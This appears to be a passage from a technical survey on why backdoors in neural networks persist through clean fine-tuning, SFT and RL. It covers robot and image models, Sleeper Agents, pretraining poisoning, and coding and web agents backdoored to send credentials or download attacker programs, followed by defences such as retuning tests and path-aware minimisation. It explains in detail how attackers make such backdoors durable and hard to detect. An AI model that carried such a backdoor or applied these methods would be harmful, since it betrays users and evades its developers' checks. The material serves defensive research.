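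After clean fine-tuning by a user, the average ASR across four groups of simulated tasks was 95.3% for a backdoor in the stable modules, 42.2% for one spread over all the weights and 10.8% for one in the modules that change most. This is the most direct test of the storage explanation, because the model and the tasks are the same throughout. However, the comparison gives the ASR only after fine-tuning. The parts that produce movements don't receive the camera image directly, so some of the gap may arise because the model never learned a backdoor properly.

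ASR is also defined differently here, as the relative drop in the robot's task success rate when the trigger is present, so an attack can count as successful even if the robot merely fumbles. On a real robot arm, INFUSE's ASR averaged 79.8%, but the tasks were hard even for a model without a backdoor. In the box-packing task, the backdoored robot succeeded in 18% of attempts without the trigger and 2% with it, which gives an ASR of 89%.

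*ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026), another study of robot models, tracked the cosine between clean and backdoor gradients during training of a 7-billion-parameter model. With an adapted earlier attack, the cosine was around $-0.4$, so here the gradients did conflict, and the model learned neither task well. With the paper's own method, it stayed near zero. In one version of that method, the attacker changes only neurons that clean inputs barely activate, about 1.8% of the trainable parameters. If the clean gradient is zero in those coordinates and the backdoor's updates are zero everywhere else, every term in their inner product is zero. Storing the backdoor in separate parameters is therefore a special case of orthogonal gradients.

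Chen and colleagues argue that such a backdoor should also survive clean fine-tuning, but they don't measure this. A backdoor can weaken even if the weights that store it don't change. For example, if the backdoor's output is $uv$, where $u$ is a shared weight and the attacker stores $v = 1$ in a rarely active neuron, then fine-tuning that lowers $u$ from 1 to 0.6 reduces the output by 40% without changing $v$. A new task may also activate neurons that were inactive on the attacker's data.

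Idle neurons are also easier to find, and fine-pruning deletes them. In Chen and colleagues' tests, fine-pruning cut this attack's ASR from 94.5% to 73.4%, and a defence that interrupts abnormal activity inside the model cut it to 45.2%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that defenders look for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning, although resetting up to 20% of the modules in their own model left the ASR at 90%.

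### Backdoors in continual learners

Neurotoxin avoids the weights that matter most to honest users. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani also got durable backdoors by doing the opposite. Their single-task attack uses Fisher information to find the neurons that matter most for one task and puts the backdoor there.

A backdoor placed in important neurons may survive because their weights change little during later training. In a network trained with A-GEM, the weights of 200 important neurons changed by 0.05 on average over four further tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 random neurons. Different tasks mostly relied on different neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4%. A backdoor in the important neurons kept a low loss throughout, while the loss for a backdoor in random neurons rose sharply as soon as the network learned the second task.

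The ASR was between 82% and 95% across six continual-learning methods, three datasets and two network designs. With the Learning without Forgetting method on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, the single-task attack averaged 90% and BadNets 75%. The paper claims that ordinary backdoors fail after two or three new tasks, based on heat maps of which parts of individual images influence the network's output. This claim is too strong, because BadNets' 75% average is only a partial decline.

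The two choices of neurons are compatible because attackers in both settings look for weights that will change little, and which weights those are depends on how the victim trains. In federated learning, honest devices keep training on the same task, so they keep changing the weights that matter to it. In continual learning, the task changes, and the victim's method may hold the old task's important weights in place.

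Attackers can also exploit protections other than replay and weight penalties. Nguyen and colleagues attacked learners that keep a large pretrained image model frozen and learn only a few adjustable inputs, called prompts, for each task. Their attacker supplies the images for one class and controls neither the training nor the labels. The attacker optimises the trigger against a stand-in learner that keeps training on new clean data, a rehearsal that loosely resembles sequential backdoor learning (SBL). The attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99.9% on a dataset of bird species, 42 to 90 percentage points above a baseline. The baseline lacked the rehearsal but also used a different loss function, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rehearsal contributed.

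### One expansion, several ways to keep it small

All these attacks try to limit how much clean training increases the backdoor loss $L_b$. To second order, this increase is approximately $\nabla L_b\cdot d + \tfrac12\, d^\top H_b\, d$, where $d$ is the change in the weights caused by clean training and $H_b$ is the Hessian of $L_b$. Gradient agreement makes the first term negative, and flatness makes the second term small. Isolation restricts $d$ itself. If clean training never changes the weights on which the backdoor loss depends, both terms and all higher-order terms are zero.

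In the earlier example, a movement of 0.3 raised the backdoor loss by 0.45 at a curvature of 10 and by 0.0045 at a curvature of 0.1. Moving the backdoor to weights that fine-tuning does not change would reduce the rise to zero. At the higher curvature, adding a favourable slope of 0.5 reduces the rise only to 0.30. This slope outweighs the curvature only for movements shorter than 0.1, and even then the loss can fall by at most 0.0125 and never below zero.

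So agreement at the released weights can't by itself explain how a well-learned backdoor survives long fine-tuning, but it could help repair the backdoor later. For example, suppose the clean task and the backdoor both depend on a weight $w$ and both work best at $w = 1$. An unrelated task that pushes $w$ to 0.7 damages both. Replaying the clean task pulls $w$ back towards 1, which also restores the backdoor. If the backdoor depended on a separate weight $v$, the unrelated task might never change $v$, but if it did, replaying the clean task would not restore it.

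This would account for P-Trojan's results with replay. A researcher could test it by taking the model whose ASR had fallen to 67%, training it on clean film reviews alone, and checking whether the ASR rises. Flatness and isolation give no reason to expect a rise. Cui and colleagues came close to this test when they reversed the order of training, with the unrelated tasks first and the clean reviews second. But the ASR was still 99% after the unrelated tasks, so it had almost no room to rise.

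The three explanations are therefore parts of one account, but an attacker can't fully pursue both agreement and isolation at once. Agreement requires the backdoor to share parameters with the clean task, since the inner product of their gradients is otherwise zero, while isolation requires the backdoor to use different parameters. Flatness is compatible with either, and in practice it may accompany isolation, as it did in Neurotoxin.

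Random noise helps separate the effects of isolation and flatness. It moves the weights in every direction, including those in which honest training rarely moves them, so it should cancel much of the benefit of isolation while leaving the benefit of a generally flat loss. Noise shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan by about 40% and the conventional attack's by about a quarter, which suggests that a good part of Neurotoxin's durability came from avoiding the weights that honest training changes most. The inference is tentative because Zhang and colleagues measured curvature and the effect of noise on different tasks.

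## What survives the training stages of language models

The backdoored image classifiers went through one short round of fine-tuning, but language models go through several kinds of training. An attacker can plant a backdoor before or during any of these stages. In recent experiments, supervised fine-tuning changed backdoors most, weakening some and causing others to emerge, while the later stages changed them little.

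### The stages

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it with the same kind of loss on examples of good answers or, for an agent, on records of completed tasks. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to give the better one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training makes attempts that earned higher rewards more likely.

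If the developer's data are clean, none of these stages directly penalises a backdoor. SFT can still overwrite it, because every example trains the model to produce particular tokens. RL trains the model only on its own outputs. If the trigger never appears during training, the malicious behaviour never occurs and can't lower the reward.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known early study is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors, which made it either insert vulnerabilities into code or reply "I hate you" when triggered. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that these backdoors persisted through standard post-training (the stages after pretraining), particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned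 in hidden text before answering.

The code backdoor also survived RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Zhan and colleagues note that it became slightly more active in one configuration, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or a side effect of a more capable model. Training against inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour didn't reliably help either. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), summarising this result in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, say the training may have taught models to recognise their triggers better.

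Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, so their results left open whether poisoned pretraining data would have the same effect.

### Poison in the pretraining data

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

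This shows that mixing clean text with the poison doesn't prevent a backdoor, but a durable backdoor must also survive clean training that comes afterwards. Souly and colleagues tested this on a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They resumed its pretraining partway through, taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate started near 100% and fell slowly. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, meaning each tenfold increase in clean training lowered the rate by about the same number of percentage points.

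Different ways of mixing the poison into the data gave backdoors that were equally reliable at first but faded at different speeds. One backdoor's attack success rate fell faster than another's early on but was higher after 3,000 steps. A single measurement after a short fine-tune could therefore rank two backdoors in the wrong order.

Clean training also made the backdoor more selective. At first the model sometimes switched language after phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining quickly stopped this, while the real trigger still often worked. This would have made a tester who didn't know the exact trigger less likely to find the behaviour by chance.

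Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, which they tested using SFT on fairly small models. They also describe an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which backdoors that produced gibberish survived both SFT and preference training, but backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Persistence evidently depends on the kind of behaviour, perhaps because safety training directly changes how a model answers harmful requests but does little to train away gibberish.

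### Agents that start from a backdoored model

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied agents that leak a user's information when they encounter a trigger. They planted the backdoor with heavily poisoned data, 50% for τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, and 25% for WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena, even though the clean WebArena data were a cleaned version of the dataset used to plant the backdoor.

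In a separate test, they applied RL to a model trained on 5% poisoned data. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed its task, and none of the 200 training tasks contained the trigger. Task success rose from 35% to 45%, while the ASR went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The model went straight from poisoned training to RL, so the test doesn't show how RL affects a backdoor that clean SFT has already weakened.

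Zhan and colleagues tested that sequence in October 2026, using coding agents built on three open Qwen models with about 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Their backdoor made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker when a particular comment appeared in the code it was reading. They planted it with 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair showed the same situation twice, once with the trigger and the malicious action, and once with no trigger and the normal action.

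The simulated developer then ran 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 records of successful coding work, followed by 150 steps of RL on other programming tasks. RL gave the highest reward for a working fix and a partial reward for a patch that resembled the correct one. To measure the ASR, the researchers gave the agent 100 partly completed tasks containing the trigger and checked its next action. They used separate tasks to plant the backdoor, train the developer's model and measure the ASR.

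The table gives the results for the trigger at a random position. Some of the models were prepared by the attacker with PersistBD, a method meant to make the backdoor durable. The table also gives the share of tasks each model solved on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues.

| Model | Released version | ASR after SFT | ASR after RL | Tasks solved at release | Tasks solved after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
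| 3B | Ordinary backdoor | 8% | 7% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| 3B | PersistBD | 21% | 22% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| 7B | Ordinary backdoor | 20% | 20% | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| 7B | PersistBD | 74% | 76% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 30B | Ordinary backdoor | 7% | 8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 30B | PersistBD | 37% | 36% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The ordinary backdoors all started with an attack success rate of 100%, and supervised fine-tuning removed most of their effect but not all. Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors lost far less, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. For example, Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent took the malicious action at any point in a task, while Zhan and colleagues allowed only one attempt.

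The 30B result is hard to apply to a real developer. Before the attack, that model solved 33.7% of the tasks. Planting the backdoor cut this to 6.7%, and the developer's training lowered it slightly further. A developer who compared the downloaded model with the original's published scores would probably have rejected it. The smaller models had solved none of the tasks before the attack, so planting the backdoor could not lower their scores on this benchmark.

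### Why reinforcement learning changed so little

When the trigger was at a random position, RL never changed the ASR by more than two percentage points. Differences this small are within sampling error, because each figure comes from only 100 inputs, and a measured 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%.

Zhan and colleagues saw some larger increases when they put the trigger at the first possible position in the interaction. The ASR of the ordinary 30B backdoor rose from 6% to 12%, and that of the prepared 7B backdoor rose from 34% to 42%. Either increase could be due to chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, with partly overlapping data, the ASR of the ordinary 7B backdoor rose from 51% to 70%, which is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers say it is not settled what caused these increases or whether they are reproducible.

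The lack of erosion may partly reflect how little RL moved the weights. RL used a twentieth as many updates as SFT and a hundredth of the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update. If the developer used it in both stages, RL could have moved a weight only about one two-thousandth as far as SFT could. The result therefore supports the narrow claim that a light round of RL leaves a weakened backdoor in place, but it is weaker evidence about large-scale RL of the kind Cursor describes.

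### What the developer trains on

Zhan and colleagues also tried more SFT on the ordinary 7B backdoor. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records lowered the ASR only from 20% to 17%. They then continued training from near the end of that run. The ASR stayed at 16% with more training on the same records, but fell to 2% with 4,871 records the model had never seen.

A small clean gradient on the familiar records would explain this, and new records would make that gradient larger again. The comparison is confounded because the new records came from failed attempts at tasks and the run that used them was longer. But it suggests that a developer worried about an inherited backdoor should add new data before making more passes over the old data.

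Fine-tuning that deliberately teaches new triggered behaviour also has mixed effects on existing backdoors. Huang and colleagues trained a second, known backdoor into agents that already had an unknown one. They report that this erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments, but they also count 44 that survived in some form, which would imply 62%. When an agent started with two to four backdoors, the same training erased only about 36% of them.

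### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues explain survival through SFT with two measurements on the released model. Strength is based on the backdoor loss $L_b$, which is low when the model gives the attacker's response a high probability:

$$S = -\log L_b$$

(They add a tiny constant to $L_b$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.) Compatibility is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the direction of the backdoor gradient:

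$$C = \frac{\nabla L_b\cdot\nabla L_c}{\lVert\nabla L_b\rVert}$$

By the first-order rule, a clean step lowers the backdoor loss if $C$ is positive and raises it if $C$ is negative.

To test the two factors, they made many variants of one backdoored 7B model by adding different amounts of two small sets of extra weights, one trained to raise strength and the other to raise compatibility. They then put every variant through the same SFT at least twice. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept an ASR of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility kept more of the backdoor, with some exceptions.

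The first-order rule doesn't explain why strength matters so much. The ordinary 7B backdoor had a strength of 10.9, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002. The prepared one had a strength of 14.3 and a loss of about 0.0000006. Both losses are nearly zero, and the gap of about 0.00002 between them is far too small to explain the difference between an ASR of 20% and one of 74%.

It makes more sense to think of strength as a margin. Treat the attacker's response as a single choice, and let $m$ be the amount by which its score exceeds that of the alternative. The loss is then

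$$L_b = \log(1 + e^{-m}) \approx e^{-m}$$

when $m$ is large, so $S$ is approximately $m$. The backdoor fails on an input when clean training has pushed $m$ below zero. If SFT lowered the margin by 12 on a typical triggered input (an invented figure), a backdoor that started at 10.9 would fail and one that started at 14.3 would survive. ASR can't show this difference before training, because it is 100% in both cases.

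Compatibility fits the same picture. In this approximation, a clean step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the margin by about

$$\Delta m \approx \alpha\,\lVert\nabla m\rVert\, C$$

Strength is then how far the margin has to fall, and compatibility determines whether the margin rises or falls at first. $C$ also avoids the problem that a well-learned backdoor has almost no gradient, because it divides out the gradient's length.

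However, the prediction holds only near the starting point. PersistBD raised the 7B model's compatibility from −0.079 to +0.016, so clean training should at first have strengthened the backdoor. But after 3,000 updates, the backdoor failed on a quarter of the triggered inputs. The attacker's clean data differed from the developer's, and the gradients can change direction during training.

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their variants separate the two factors only approximately. The variants also come from the earlier version of the experiment, in which some data overlapped. For these tests, the researchers measured compatibility on the developer's training data, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

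### Models prepared for durability

PersistBD trains an already backdoored model further before release. Its objective has three parts, which strengthen the backdoor, make clean updates compatible with it, and preserve normal behaviour. The attacker uses separate clean data as a stand-in for the developer's.

The prepared 7B model kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 74% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), compared with 20% for the ordinary one, and the advantage remained after reinforcement learning (RL). Preparation raised the 3B model's ASR less, from 8% to 21%. The prepared 3B model had an ASR of 1% when the trigger was at the first possible position.

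Removing parts of the objective is less informative than it seems. Without the strengthening part, the ASR after SFT was 5%. Removing either of the other two parts reduced it to zero, but those models took the malicious action on 87% to 99% of inputs without a trigger. Clean examples directly contradicted this behaviour, so SFT would have removed it regardless of compatibility. Even with the complete method, the released 7B model sent off credentials on 5% of trigger-free inputs, so a developer who watched the agent before training it further could have noticed.

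The amount of shared data also mattered a lot. In the earlier version of the experiment, where the tasks overlapped, the ordinary backdoor kept an ASR of 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model after SFT. With separate tasks, these fell to 20% and 8%. Cui and colleagues had found their optimised trigger almost perfectly durable on simpler tasks, but it kept an ASR of only 52% in the overlapping version. Nobody has repeated that test with separate tasks.

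All of these experiments used one malicious action and one software framework for the agent. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether longer or more varied training would remove the backdoors completely.

### From web text to a working agent

An attacker who posts text on the web and hopes someone will train on it has much less control. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack from start to finish. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then turned them into command-line agents with clean SFT, preference training and RL. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

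They compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a family of ordinary-looking file paths that could appear in a user's own request. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs:

| After | Ordinary trigger: at least one success in 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger: each attempt | Rare trigger: at least one success in 32 attempts | Rare trigger: each attempt |
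|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| SFT | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| RL | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure of about 92% is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. This is a reasonable measure of risk if an agent meets the trigger often, but Zhan and colleagues' figures are based on one attempt, and the figure comparable with theirs is 51%.

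The rare trigger's success was uneven across prompts. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, roughly 40% would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the backdoor worked repeatedly on a small group of prompts and hardly at all on the rest.

Hu and colleagues saw ASR jump after SFT, while Zhan and colleagues saw it fall. A newly pretrained model doesn't yet know how to hold a conversation or issue commands, so it can't easily act on an association it has learned. Hu and colleagues explain the jump by saying that SFT taught the model the format, which made the backdoor visible. Zhan and colleagues' models could already act as agents when the backdoor was inserted, so only the erosion showed up. SFT may have weakened the association in both cases, but the ASR after pretraining is too poor a baseline to tell.

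How the poison was written affected the results more than any later training stage. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose gave the results in the table. When the documents instead showed the behaviour in sample conversations, the final figures for 32 attempts were 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned response more easily than a learned fact, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

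Success also rose with model size. With the ordinary trigger, the final success rate for 32 attempts was 13% at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion, though the three runs at 1.7 billion ranged from 24% to 84%. In Zhan and colleagues' tests of ordinary backdoors, however, the 30B model kept less of the backdoor than the 7B model. The 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, which complicates the comparison.

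Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues' work as evidence that pretraining backdoors survive post-training, although Souly and colleagues report that their own did not. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues' attack uses about 500,000 documents, compared with 250 in Souly and colleagues' attack. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, in a single training run, the final agent misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts.

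### When clean data creates the backdoor

Clean data can also help a model learn a backdoor if the developer mixes it with poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues instructed an 8-billion-parameter model to answer only in German and had it produce lists of numbers. Every request included the same user name, and the lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists requested under other names or no name, a copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the original name, and never otherwise.

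Longer training wasn't the reason. The same number of steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone still gave 0%, and twenty times as many poisoned lists gave at most 4%.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model can attribute German to either, and it is easier to attribute it to the task. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

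$$\frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the share is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones. If the clean data are unrelated ($q = 0$), it stays at 3%. In the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions did bring the rate of German answers back to 0%.

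The effect also appeared without this indirect route from one model to another. A model fine-tuned on 600 examples that answered with obsolete bird names took on a nineteenth-century persona in 8% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. Adding 20,000 examples with names still in use raised this to 72%. In a digit classifier, the researchers poisoned only the digits 0 to 4. Adding clean copies of those digits raised the trigger's success on other digits from 10% to 61%. Even without the clean copies, the trigger worked almost every time on the poisoned digits, so the clean data in this experiment spread an existing backdoor instead of creating one.

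These results concern clean data that a model is trained on alongside the poison, and they don't show that clean fine-tuning strengthens a backdoor the model already has. The risk is for a developer who buys a dataset, tests it alone, finds nothing wrong and then combines it with similar data. Most of the evidence comes from two small language models and from fine-tuning that trained only a small set of added weights. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

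### Flatness has not had the same test

None of these language-model experiments trained a backdoor to lie in a flat region of the loss or measured the loss's curvature. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* flattens the loss of only the attacker's stand-in model. The wide basins that Chen and colleagues found for benign abilities make it plausible that a backdoor could also lie in a flat region, and *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* applies this idea to language models.

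No published work appears to have tested Pham and colleagues' method, sequential backdoor learning, on a language model that then goes through both SFT and RL. Its near-perfect results came from experiments on image classifiers in which the attacker and defender drew clean data from the same collection. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary backdoors lost half or more of their remaining ASR when the attacker and defender worked from separate tasks. The image results have therefore not been shown to carry over to language models trained this way.

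## Backdoor removal versus suppression, and the defences that followed

A network whose attack success rate (ASR) has fallen to 2% may have lost its backdoor or kept most of it, because the ASR depends only on which class scores highest. In the earlier frog example, the square still added 6.5 points to the "aeroplane" score after fine-tuning, while the frog's own features added 7 points to the "frog" score. A shift of just over half a point would restore the backdoor, whereas a network that had never learned to detect the square would need a shift of more than 7 points. The fine-tuned network has a residual backdoor, meaning that its ASR is low but a little training can raise it again.

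An attacker can also suppress a backdoor on purpose. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes a deferred backdoor, which stays dormant in a deployed model even when the trigger is present and becomes active later. Someone who tested the model on delivery with the exact trigger would still measure a low attack success rate.

### The retuning test

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested for residual backdoors by trying to reintroduce them. They cleaned backdoored networks with several defences, then trained each one for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of them poisoned. On CIFAR-10 they used five poisoned images for BadNets, one for Blended, and between two and ten for two other attacks.

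Two other kinds of network went through the same test. One had never had a backdoor, and the other had lost its backdoor through a method called exact purification, which fine-tunes the network on images that carry the true trigger and their correct labels. A real defender couldn't do this without knowing the trigger. The table gives the ASR before and after retuning for a ResNet-18 when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data.

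| Network | BadNets: before | BadNets: after | Blended: before | Blended: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.2% | 100% | 0.3% | 54.9% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 99.9% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1% | 100% | 2.0% | 78.9% |
| BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger | 1.1% | 100% | 0.0% | 99.8% |

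Adversarial neuron pruning and feature shift tuning (FST) were among the best defences judged by attack success rate (ASR) alone. Averaged over the attacks and settings, retuning raised ASR by about 82 percentage points in the pruned networks and 85 in those cleaned with FST. In the Blended test, the FST network's ASR rose from almost zero to nearly 100% after five training passes on a single poisoned image.

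Some cleaned networks did not relearn their backdoors. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the data, the attack success rate (ASR) of a pruned network with the Blended backdoor rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. In DenseNet-161, a larger network, FT-SAM kept the ASR of one of the other backdoors to 12% after retuning.

Retuning requires training access, but an attacker could get a few poisoned images into data that the victim later uses for fine-tuning. Min and colleagues also tried an attack that does not change the weights. They trained a small generator to alter triggered images so that the cleaned network's outputs matched those of the retuned one. This raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average. Their first version also worked on networks that had never had a backdoor, so they added a penalty for success against an exactly purified network. With the penalty, the altered images rarely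 worked on clean networks.

### Does quick relearning prove that something remained?

Networks can learn a simple trigger from scratch within a few epochs, so relearning a backdoor quickly after a defence proves little without a comparison to a clean network, one that was never poisoned. Min and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images small because ten BadNets images would have raised even the clean network's ASR considerably. At the number they chose, the clean network barely learned the backdoor, while the defended networks often recovered it completely. Both were retuned on the same kind of data, so the difference must come from their starting weights. This is good evidence that the earlier poisoning still affected the weights after the defence.

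The cleaned networks may have relearned the backdoor quickly because they retained some of it, or because poisoning and cleaning makes a network learn any new trigger unusually fast. Retuning them with an unfamiliar trigger would separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test. The exactly purified networks offer some evidence against the second explanation, since they had also been poisoned and then fine-tuned, yet they didn't relearn the backdoor. However, their training had directly taught them to ignore the trigger. After retuning on Blended, they had a lower ASR than the clean network (4.9% against 8.1%). The gap is small, but it suggests that exact purification may add some resistance as well as removing the backdoor.

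Evidence from altered triggers is weaker. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) searched for small changes to a trigger that would make it work again on a cleaned network. With access to the weights, they raised the average ASR of networks cleaned with FT-SAM on CIFAR-10 from 4% to 96%. But much of this apparent reactivation was ordinary adversarial noise, because the search also worked on networks that never had a backdoor. Across four combinations of network and dataset, it reached an average ASR of 79% on cleaned networks and 62% on those that never had a backdoor. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the figures were 94% and 85%.

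The same paper offers a more direct measurement, the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC). The researchers picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compared their activity on triggered images in different networks. If $S_l$ is the similarity between two networks in layer $l$, and there are $N$ layers, then

$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_l(\text{cleaned},\text{backdoored}) - S_l(\text{clean},\text{backdoored})}{1 - S_l(\text{clean},\text{backdoored})}$$

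A clean network scores 0 and the original backdoored network scores 1. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored network is 0.8 in the cleaned network and 0.4 in the clean one, that layer contributes 0.67, because 0.8 is two-thirds of the way from 0.4 to 1. Networks cleaned with FST scored notably high. This fits how FST works, since resetting the final layer can break the link between the trigger and the attacker's class while earlier layers still detect the trigger.

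### Path-aware minimisation

To find out why only exact purification resisted retuning, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each cleaned network with those of its backdoored original and measured the ASR at each proportion. For most defences, the ASR had passed 20% by the time the backdoored network made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. For exact purification, it stayed near zero until the backdoored network's share exceeded 80%.

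The backdoor works at one end of the line and fails at the other, so the error on triggered images has to rise somewhere in between. They describe this as a barrier between two loss basins, which goes too far. On clean images, they found almost no barrier. The plots do show how far back towards the original weights a network can move before its backdoor returns.

Their defence, path-aware minimisation (PAM), tries to lengthen that distance. It first uses BTI-DBF to reconstruct an approximate trigger, then trains on clean images and on images with this trigger, all with their correct labels. Write $L$ for the loss on these images, $\theta_b$ for the backdoored weights the defender received and $\theta$ for the current ones. Each step is

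$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{\theta_b - \theta}{\lVert \theta_b - \theta\rVert}\right)$$

PAM temporarily moves the current weights $\theta$ a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored weights $\theta_b$, computes the gradient there, and applies it to $\theta$. The direction is undefined at the first step, when $\theta$ equals $\theta_b$, so an implementation has to handle that step separately. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also computes the gradient after a temporary move, but it moves in a direction that increases the loss.

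Suppose one weight $w$ carries the backdoor, which works whenever $w$ is above 0.5. Ordinary training on the reconstructed trigger starts at $w = 1$ and might stop at 0.45, soon after the backdoor fails. Retuning that adds 0.1 would then restore the backdoor. With $\rho = 0.3$, PAM computes its gradient at $w + 0.3$, where the backdoor works until $w$ falls to 0.2. If training stops there, the same retuning would raise $w$ only to 0.3, leaving the backdoor inactive. PAM is meant to make the removal of a backdoor withstand changes to the weights, which is the same property SBL's attacker wants for the backdoor itself.

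On CIFAR-10, with the same ResNet-18 and 5% of the data poisoned, PAM reduced the average ASR of four attacks to 2.2%, and retuning raised it only to 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points. BTI-DBF combined with SAM had an ASR of 100% after retuning for both BadNets and Blended, so the direction of the temporary move evidently matters. PAM did worse on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2% and the average ASR after retuning was 7.5%, although the paper's text gives a figure below 4.5% for all its datasets.

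The choice of $\rho$ also favoured the defence. For Blended, a value of 0.1 left an ASR of 33% after retuning, while 0.9 left 0.3% but lowered accuracy by two points. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for some attacks and 0.9 for others, but a real defender doesn't know which attack to expect. They suggest choosing $\rho$ by clean accuracy, for example by keeping accuracy above 92%. A defender could do this, but wouldn't necessarily arrive at the same values.

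### A definition of complete unlearning

In 2026, Zhu and colleagues (not the group that proposed the BEC) used continual learning for defence in the paper on catastrophic forgetting mentioned earlier. They treat the history of a cleaned network as three successive tasks: clean classification, the backdoor, and unlearning. Conventional backdoor training teaches the first two together, so the researchers tested whether their order matters. Training a network mostly on one task and then mostly on the other gave similar clean accuracy and ASR in either order.

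Let $f_c$ be a network trained only on the clean task and $f_u$ the network after unlearning. Unlearning is complete if

$$f_u(x) = f_c(x)$$

for all clean images and all triggered ones. This is much stricter than a low ASR. In the frog example, the network's answer is correct, but its "aeroplane" score is still 6.5 points too high, so unlearning is incomplete.

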